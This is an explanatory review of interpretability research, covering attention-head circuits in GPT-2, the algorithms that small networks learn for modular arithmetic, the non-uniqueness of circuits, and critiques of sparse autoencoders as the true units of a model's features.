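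Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They counted the top 2% of heads on this score as function-vector heads, and the top 2% on a test of copying random sequences as induction heads.

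In seven of the twelve models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the induction and function-vector scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads scored higher on copying than about 90% of all heads, so an experiment that removes many induction heads will probably also remove some function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with over a billion weights, this lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy severely, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

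The comparison may slightly favour function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens. They reduced this advantage by testing the heads on different tasks from those used to select them.

This conflicts with the 2022 result mainly because the two studies measured different things. "In-context learning" had referred to two abilities, predicting later words in a long text and inferring a task from a few examples. By Olsson and colleagues' measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference shrank with scale.

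Induction heads and function-vector heads may still be linked. In seven models whose training history was available, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high copying scores that later declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that copying is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more abstract one. However, they did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training, and some function-vector heads never had a high copying score.

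Induction heads exist and copy as their discoverers described, and the evidence still supports their leading role in small attention-only models. But function-vector heads better explain few-shot learning in large models, and induction heads may be their precursors.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Later in 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain a whole behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 attention heads. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to" with the indirect object, in this case "Mary". GPT-2 Small prefers the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time.

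Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. Three main groups of heads do this:

- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- **S-inhibition heads** act at the end of the sentence ("S" stands for the subject, John). They collect this information and steer the next group's attention away from "John".
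- **Name-mover heads** also act at the end. They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It includes induction heads, which here pass on the position of the repeated name instead of copying the token after it. A head's name may therefore describe its job on one task but not on another. Another group, the *negative name movers*, lowers the logit of the name it attends to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

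To find the heads, they worked backwards from the output, patching the path from one head to another with activations from a sentence that had three different names. To test what a name-mover head does, they calculated what it would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The next test was whether the circuit could do the task alone. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three different names. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. For the whole model this difference averaged 3.56, and for the circuit it was lower by 0.46:

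3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 87%

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 rules out repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

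### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, took over the same role. A researcher relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

Backups also mean that a high score, such as the 87%, doesn't show that a circuit is a complete explanation. If a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task, either one would score 100% alone, even though it leaves out the other. Wang and colleagues proposed a test of *completeness*, in which they remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and check whether both get worse by the same amount. In the example, if the explanation includes only the first circuit, removing that circuit's heads leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model can still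 do the task with the second circuit.

The 26-head circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole group of heads. It failed when they searched for the most damaging sets, which produced gaps between the circuit and the full model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads did about equally badly in this search. Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward layers in place throughout, although the model cannot do the task without those layers.

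### What the 87% measures

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in slightly different ways. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the model's did. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated the other heads' outputs at every position in the sentence, including the positions named in the circuit.

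Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the model and 3 for the circuit on one sentence, and 1 and 2 on another. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a perfect score:

(3 + 2) ÷ (4 + 1) = 100%

Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 137.5%. The circuit is wrong about both sentences despite its perfect score. The real circuit's scores also varied a lot from one sentence to the next, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

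Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting activations to zero destroys that information, so the circuit would also have to determine that a name is needed. They showed the effect in two tiny transformers built from known programs. Three automatic methods had earlier seemed to miss parts of the correct circuits, but the reference circuits assumed zero ablation and the methods used a different kind. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three methods found the correct circuits exactly.

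The 87% figure is therefore correct, but it supports only the narrower claim that the circuit can choose between two names when the rest of the model supplies the setting.

### The dispute over patched directions

Makelov and colleagues found their patching illusion in GPT-2 Small on this same task. Patching one direction weakened the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the whole layer containing that direction did not.

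In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered explanations that researchers would want to accept. They attributed the illusions in the experiments to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions, but agreed that the examples had been useful to the field.

The reply weakens the general criticism of methods that search for directions, but a successful patch is still not sufficient evidence by itself, because its effect needs to be checked against the behaviour of the full layer. The dispute has little bearing on the 26 heads, because Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of whole heads with values those heads really produce.

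### Right answers and wrong answers

An explanation of how a model chooses names should also cover its wrong choices. For *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues collected 884 errors that GPT-2 Small made on 100,000 sentences. They compared the model's choices with those of the 26-head circuit and three circuits found automatically. When they used average values in place of the parts of the model outside each circuit, the circuits' choices matched the model's on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

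The 26-head circuit reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors. Since there are only two names to choose from, it gave the right answer to nearly 85% of the sentences that the model got wrong, so something outside the circuit was causing those mistakes.

The model's errors may mostly be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close. Every circuit on this task still reproduced a smaller share of the errors than of the correct answers. On some other tasks this gap shrank considerably. On a task about completing Python documentation, one automatic circuit reproduced a larger share of the model's errors (69.4%) than of its correct answers (65.6%).

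They then looked for the missing parts by adding 63 combinations of head and position to the 26-head circuit. On new sentences where the model made 225 errors, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

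The object in the sentence influenced many of these errors. In the larger circuit, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word, such as "bone", with information from "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. In most of those cases, the effect depended on the S-inhibition heads, which were already in the original circuit. The original account of those heads was incomplete because it described them as responding only to repeated names.

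Wang and colleagues had themselves reported gaps in their explanation, so these results narrow their claim more than they refute it. The circuit is a good partial account of how GPT-2 Small gets such sentences right, but it does not explain well when and why the model fails.

### Modular addition on a clock

Researchers have also studied small networks trained on arithmetic, where a complete explanation seems possible. In modular addition, counting starts again after a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3.

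In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained how a one-layer transformer does this with 113 numbers. The method is easier to follow with 12. Place each number n on a circle at an angle of 30 × n degrees, and describe its position by the cosine (horizontal) and sine (vertical) of the angle:

10 is at 300°, or (0.5, −0.866)

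5 is at 150°, or (−0.866, 0.5)

Adding the numbers means adding the angles, which I call A and B only for short:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = −0.433 + 0.433 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the position of 3. The network gives every possible answer, at angle C, a score of

cos(A + B − C)

The score is 1 for 3, but 2 and 4 are close behind at 0.866. Adding a second circle, with each number n at 150 × n degrees, separates them more clearly. On this circle, 3 scores 1 again and 2 and 4 score −0.866, so the total is 2 for 3 and 0 for 2 and 4. The next-highest total is now 1, for both 1 and 5.

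Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five such circles. The waves were visible in its weights and activations. Removing them ruined its answers, while removing everything else did not. Their explanation is among the most thorough of any trained network.

### The same sum on a pizza

The clock method needs to multiply cosines and sines. Later in 2023, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks solve the same problem mainly by averaging. The average of two points on the circle is the point halfway between them:

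10 and 5: ((0.5 − 0.866) ÷ 2, (−0.866 + 0.5) ÷ 2) = (−0.183, −0.183)

1 and 2: ((0.866 + 0.5) ÷ 2, (0.5 + 0.866) ÷ 2) = (0.683, 0.683)

Both pairs add up to 3, and both midpoints lie on the same diagonal line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line, and each of the other answers has a line of its own. Together the lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. The network has to identify the line without regard to which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do that with absolute values, which two ReLU neurons are enough to compute:

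|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The two methods give the same answers, but only the pizza method's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Its score shrinks as their midpoint approaches the centre of the circle. The midpoint's distance from the centre is 0.97 for 1 and 2, but only 0.26 for 10 and 5. Because 10 and 4 are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross, and this circle gives no information. With 113 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, and other circles can help with the weak cases.

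Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. A standard transformer used the clock method, and one with fixed, equal attention weights used the pizza method. Small changes in the design or starting weights could switch a network from one to the other, and some networks ran several methods side by side. The original explanation still holds for the network Nanda and colleagues studied, but another network that has learned modular addition may not use the clock method, even if its weights show the same circles.

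### Two accounts of group multiplication

Modular addition is the simplest case of combining elements of a mathematical *group*. The 120 ways of reordering five objects, for example, form a group. Doing one reordering and then another always gives the same result as a single reordering, which the network has to predict.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, published in 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks do this with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix M to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices matches doing the reorderings one after the other. The score of a possible answer c is then

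trace of M(a) × M(b) × M(c)⁻¹

The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest here when c is the right answer. For rotations of a circle, the formula gives 2 × cos(A + B − C), so the clock is a special case.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander and colleagues argued instead that networks trained to combine reorderings of five or six objects sort them into *cosets*, which are sets built from a smaller group inside the full one. For instance, the reorderings that move the first object to fourth place form a coset. If one reordering does that, and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to second, the combination moves the first object to second place. With five objects, that rules out 96 of the 120 possible answers, and a few more facts of this kind leave only one.

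Both teams supported their accounts with experiments on trained networks. It is hard to tell which account the evidence supports, because a pattern based on cosets can also be expressed in terms of the matrices, so finding mathematical traces of the matrices in the weights is consistent with both. Later in 2024, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* described further structure in such networks and took a step towards combining the two accounts. Its explanation was complete enough to prove a minimum accuracy for many of the networks, which the earlier explanations alone could not do. Both earlier accounts look incomplete, even though the networks were tiny and researchers could inspect every weight.

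### 85 circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked how many explanations would pass the usual tests if researchers looked for all of them. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits inside it that each computed XOR perfectly.

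They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first". They then looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps, meaning that changing a step and changing the matching neurons always had the same effect on the output. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total, so this evidence could not establish which algorithm the network used or where it carried it out.

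XOR has only four basic cases, so there are few inputs on which the predictions of rival explanations could differ. A larger task might rule out more explanations, but it would also have far more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues add that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control the network.

### Different circuits for the same task

Several studies in 2026 tested whether circuits in language models survive a change of prompt or method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models on a task in which the model repeats a sequence of tokens, much as an induction head would. They used rare tokens for some circuits and common tokens for others. The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences alone would suggest that the models copy rare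 and common tokens in different ways.

Further tests gave no reliable evidence that the models used separate mechanisms for different sets of tokens. Circuits found with one set generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most sets were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with similar tokens also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits that reflect a single mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them. But the study could not rule out differences at particular positions in the text or inside a component.

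In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices that analysts of the indirect-object task must make, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the layers most involved and the number of components involved. Two random combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement listed the early layers as most involved, and the second most common listed the late layers.

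Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, the layers still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to expect to reach the same conclusion.

Mahale also argues that these circuits do not reflect one mechanism, because they get different sentences right. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.015, where 1 is perfect. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right about half the time, so they were hardly doing the task. The larger circuits were about 95% accurate, but even they made different mistakes. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that circuits can reproduce a model's correct answers without reproducing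 its errors. Mahale varied the method, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the tokens and used a different task, so both results may be correct.

The circuit found can depend more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using two automatic methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

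With that method, removing a task's own circuit of heads and feed-forward layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits shared many general-purpose feed-forward layers, so a circuit could be important to a task without being specific to it. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but typically only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in the circuits for at least half the examples.

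The method used to compare circuits can determine how similar they appear. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied models that predict steps in short proofs. Many attention heads had tied scores. Two versions of a model appeared to share most of their top ten heads when a fixed rule broke the ties, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke them at random.

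One response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that keep turning up. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete examples at random, rerun the search many times and keep a component only if it appears in more than a chosen share of the runs. They prove, with high confidence, that a limited number of changes to the examples cannot alter the decision:

number of changes = log(1.5 − required share) ÷ log(probability of deleting an example), rounded down

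With a required share of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.8, the result is log 0.55 ÷ log 0.8 = 2.7, so the guarantee covers any two additions, removals or substitutions of examples. On language tasks, including the indirect-object task, the circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the search method, so a method that consistently picks the wrong components could still produce certified circuits.

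## Sparse autoencoder features as the true units, 2022–2026

Many neurons and heads do several unrelated things, which makes circuits built from them hard to understand. From 2022, researchers increasingly looked for units that were easier to interpret among the directions in a model's activations. Their main tool was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some hoped that these directions would be the concepts the model itself uses.

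### Three features in two numbers

The superposition hypothesis proposes that a network stores more *features*, or properties of the input, than it has neurons. To do so, the network must represent them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed the idea in 2022 with small artificial networks.

An example with three features and only two numbers shows how this could work. Give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

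feature A: (1, 0)

feature B: (−0.5, 0.866)

feature C: (−0.5, −0.866)

The reading of a feature's strength is the activation's value along that feature's direction, with negative values set to zero, as in a ReLU. If only A is present, with a strength of 1, the activation is (1, 0). The values along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct.

If A and B are both present, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.866), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These readings still show which features are present, but at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur together, which is plausible for language because few sentences are about both baseball and DNA.

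In this example the first number changes with all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. Under the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic neurons are what one would expect if the network's meaningful parts were directions, so they were no longer a sign that it had no such parts. The hypothesis did not provide a way to find those directions, which might number in the thousands or millions.

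### How an SAE is trained

An SAE first calculates a strength for every item in its dictionary, then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

strengths = ReLU(encoder weights × activation + biases)

reconstruction = strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + … + biases

An item in the dictionary, with its strength and direction, is called a *latent*. Researchers often also call latents "features", which makes it easy to confuse an item in the SAE with a property the model represents.

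Training adjusts the encoder weights, the directions and the biases to reduce

loss = squared size of (activation − reconstruction) + λ × sum of the strengths

The second term favours descriptions that use few latents. With the three directions above, an SAE could rebuild (1, 0) as 1 × A, or as 2 × A + 1 × B + 1 × C. Both are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. Some newer designs, such as the *TopK* SAE, don't use this penalty. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the highest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

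### From useful features to true ones

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and found latents that were much easier to name than neurons, including some for DNA sequences and legal terms. A year later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. When they amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

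Researchers were now making three claims that need different evidence. The first, superposition, is about networks and could be true even if SAEs were useless. The second is that SAEs find features that help people understand or control a model. The third and most ambitious is that a network has one true list of features and that a good enough SAE will find it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trace this last idea to a conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that a large enough dictionary might contain the "true features". They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be split into simpler ones).

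Bricken and colleagues had already seen a result that fit this idea poorly. One of their SAEs had a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents took its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They compared the latents of two SAEs by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent in the larger SAE as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7.

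Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. An earlier post on the same work, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), gives the share of new latents as about 35% in its summary, but its count for this pair also comes to 43%.

The threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, but a second test supports it. The researchers added the larger SAE's latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. Adding a latent with no match in the smaller SAE improved the reconstruction in 628 of 657 cases. Adding one that had a match made it worse in 598 of 879 cases, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, not just coarser.

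A larger dictionary can also replace basic features with combinations of them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty rewards the second solution, although "blue square" is not a basic feature.

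To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE represented the latent for Albert Einstein as a mixture of science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

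This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but weaker evidence that their parts are atomic. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, and the same sparsity pressure shaped the parts it found. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Dictionaries from different starting points

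The features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights as well as its size, so two SAEs trained with identical settings and data can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across random starts.

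Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between SAEs of equal size. Differences in models, dictionary sizes and rules for counting a match probably explain part of the gap between this figure and Paulo and Belrose's lower one. Paulo and Belrose also found that older SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. But the contents of the SAEs that gave the 94% figure changed a great deal with size.

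Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to this average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

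The unstable latents mattered much less. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. Their automatically generated descriptions were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of those for stable latents.

Unstable latents did not recur individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. When a concept needs more than one dimension, an SAE may have to choose among equally valid sets of axes, just as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes. The days of the week are a likely example, since some GPT-2 latents together arrange them in a circle, and no pair of axes through a circle is more correct than another.

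Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the effect of more training data. They trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

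This did not show up in many of the usual scores. Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already close to the reference, and the automatic score for how well descriptions fit the latents was sometimes higher with less data. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two SAEs must converge on the same features given enough data, but only under certain conditions. One is that the features are identifiable, which is the point in dispute.

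These results refute the claim that SAEs, as trained so far, find a unique and complete list of atomic features. The weaker claim that a core of important latents recurs from run to run could still be true. The results are not evidence against superposition, because a network could store features in overlapping directions even if SAEs recovered them poorly.

### Good scores from random networks

The case for SAEs had relied heavily on how easy their latents were to interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that argument by training SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a baseline, on copies with random weights.

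For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of what activated the latent. Using only this description, the same language model then judged whether the words highlighted in further examples had activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

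A network with random weights still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that word. Such a latent is easy to describe correctly, for example as "the word *river*", which may explain the control result. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of latents for more abstract concepts.

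So a high average score does not show whether an SAE has found something the model learned. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar comparison on their one-layer transformer, though, and the scores did separate the trained network from the random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models. An earlier study using chess games had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

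The result also weakens an argument for superposition. If SAEs break activations into readable pieces even when the network has learned nothing, their success on a trained network is not strong evidence about how that network stores what it has learned.

### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, to match how the data was made.

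They measured reconstruction by

explained variance = 1 − average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation

A reconstruction score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. All four types scored about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of which were very common. The TopK design recovered 43%.

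When every feature was equally common, the three weaker designs reached a reconstruction score of 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only three out of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Recovery is therefore possible in principle, but a researcher cannot tell from the reconstruction score whether it has happened.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to language models. The features in the test were independent of one another, whereas features in language models often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such co-occurrence would only make the task harder. But the test also assumes that activations are sums of a fixed list of directions, as in the superposition hypothesis.

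### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with SAEs that they had prevented from learning properly. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder weights did. In a softer version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. These are the headline results:

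| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability (automatic score) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test involves edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

The softer version needs a closer look, because it produced the near-matches on reconstruction, interpretability and editing. A similarity of 0.8 sounds restrictive but leaves a direction a lot of freedom. Take a random starting direction and any useful direction at right angles to it:

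new direction = 0.8 × random direction + 0.6 × useful direction

This satisfies the rule, and its similarity to the useful direction is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of around 0.02. The softly constrained latents could therefore learn a great deal, and their encoder weights were also free to learn.

The stricter versions did worse on several tests. Their explained variance was about 0.6, and they scored 0.57–0.63 on editing facts, against 0.72–0.74 for trained SAEs. Only about 30% of the latents with frozen encoders had an interpretability score above 0.7. However, an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70 at one setting on reading a concept from a single latent, the same as the trained one. With 73,728 latents, one is likely to correlate with the concept by chance.

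Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. This reading is right because training does improve a dictionary, though by less than people had assumed from its high scores.

### SAEs against simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary can still be useful. The natural test is whether SAEs do better on practical tasks than methods that require less compute.

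One such job is *steering*, which means changing activations to make a model write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, has a language model rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is

3 ÷ (1 ÷ fluency + 1 ÷ instruction + 1 ÷ concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Text that constantly mentions baseball but is written in broken English therefore scores zero. Even simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than any other method.

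SAEs have also been tested on classification. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE latents and compared them with other classifiers under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels. The SAE probes had no consistent advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reported that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had put enough work into the competing methods. Simpler methods could also find misleading patterns in a dataset, which had looked like a speciality of SAEs.

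In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results of their own. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks used for testing were different from those used in training. If latents corresponded to the model's real concepts, a probe that used only a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns and should work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

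Instead, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples, while about 20 latents fit them but did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the SAE was discarding relevant information. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept, in which case the SAE's lack of a feature for it would not be a flaw.

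This, together with other teams' results, persuaded the DeepMind group to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Latents had still helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have used to tell them apart. However, they thought they might have found this without SAEs.

### What defenders of SAEs replied

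Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove unwanted concepts from classifiers, objected that the probing experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that perform better on new data, since that depends on whether classifiers in general benefit from using only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

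The objection is strong against the single experiment but weaker against the whole series of failures. It also doesn't support the claim of a true dictionary. Marks did not defend that claim and was content to regard SAEs as a form of "fancy clustering" with some link to the model's mechanisms.

A more common defence is that classification and steering are unfair tests of SAEs, because both start from a concept chosen in advance. A linear probe needs labelled examples to detect harmful requests, for instance, while an SAE is trained without labels and so may reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. If SAEs are used only to suggest ideas, their dictionaries don't need to be unique or complete, because researchers can check each suggestion by other means.

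Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, challenged the steering results. They suspected that many latents steered poorly because they were mislabeled. *AxBench* had used labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

With these labels, steering in Gemma-2-9B performed nearly as well on several of the forums as LoRA, which retrains a model by adding a small set of weights. It was still worse than prompting. According to the paper's subtitle, SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but the evidence supports this only for some baselines.

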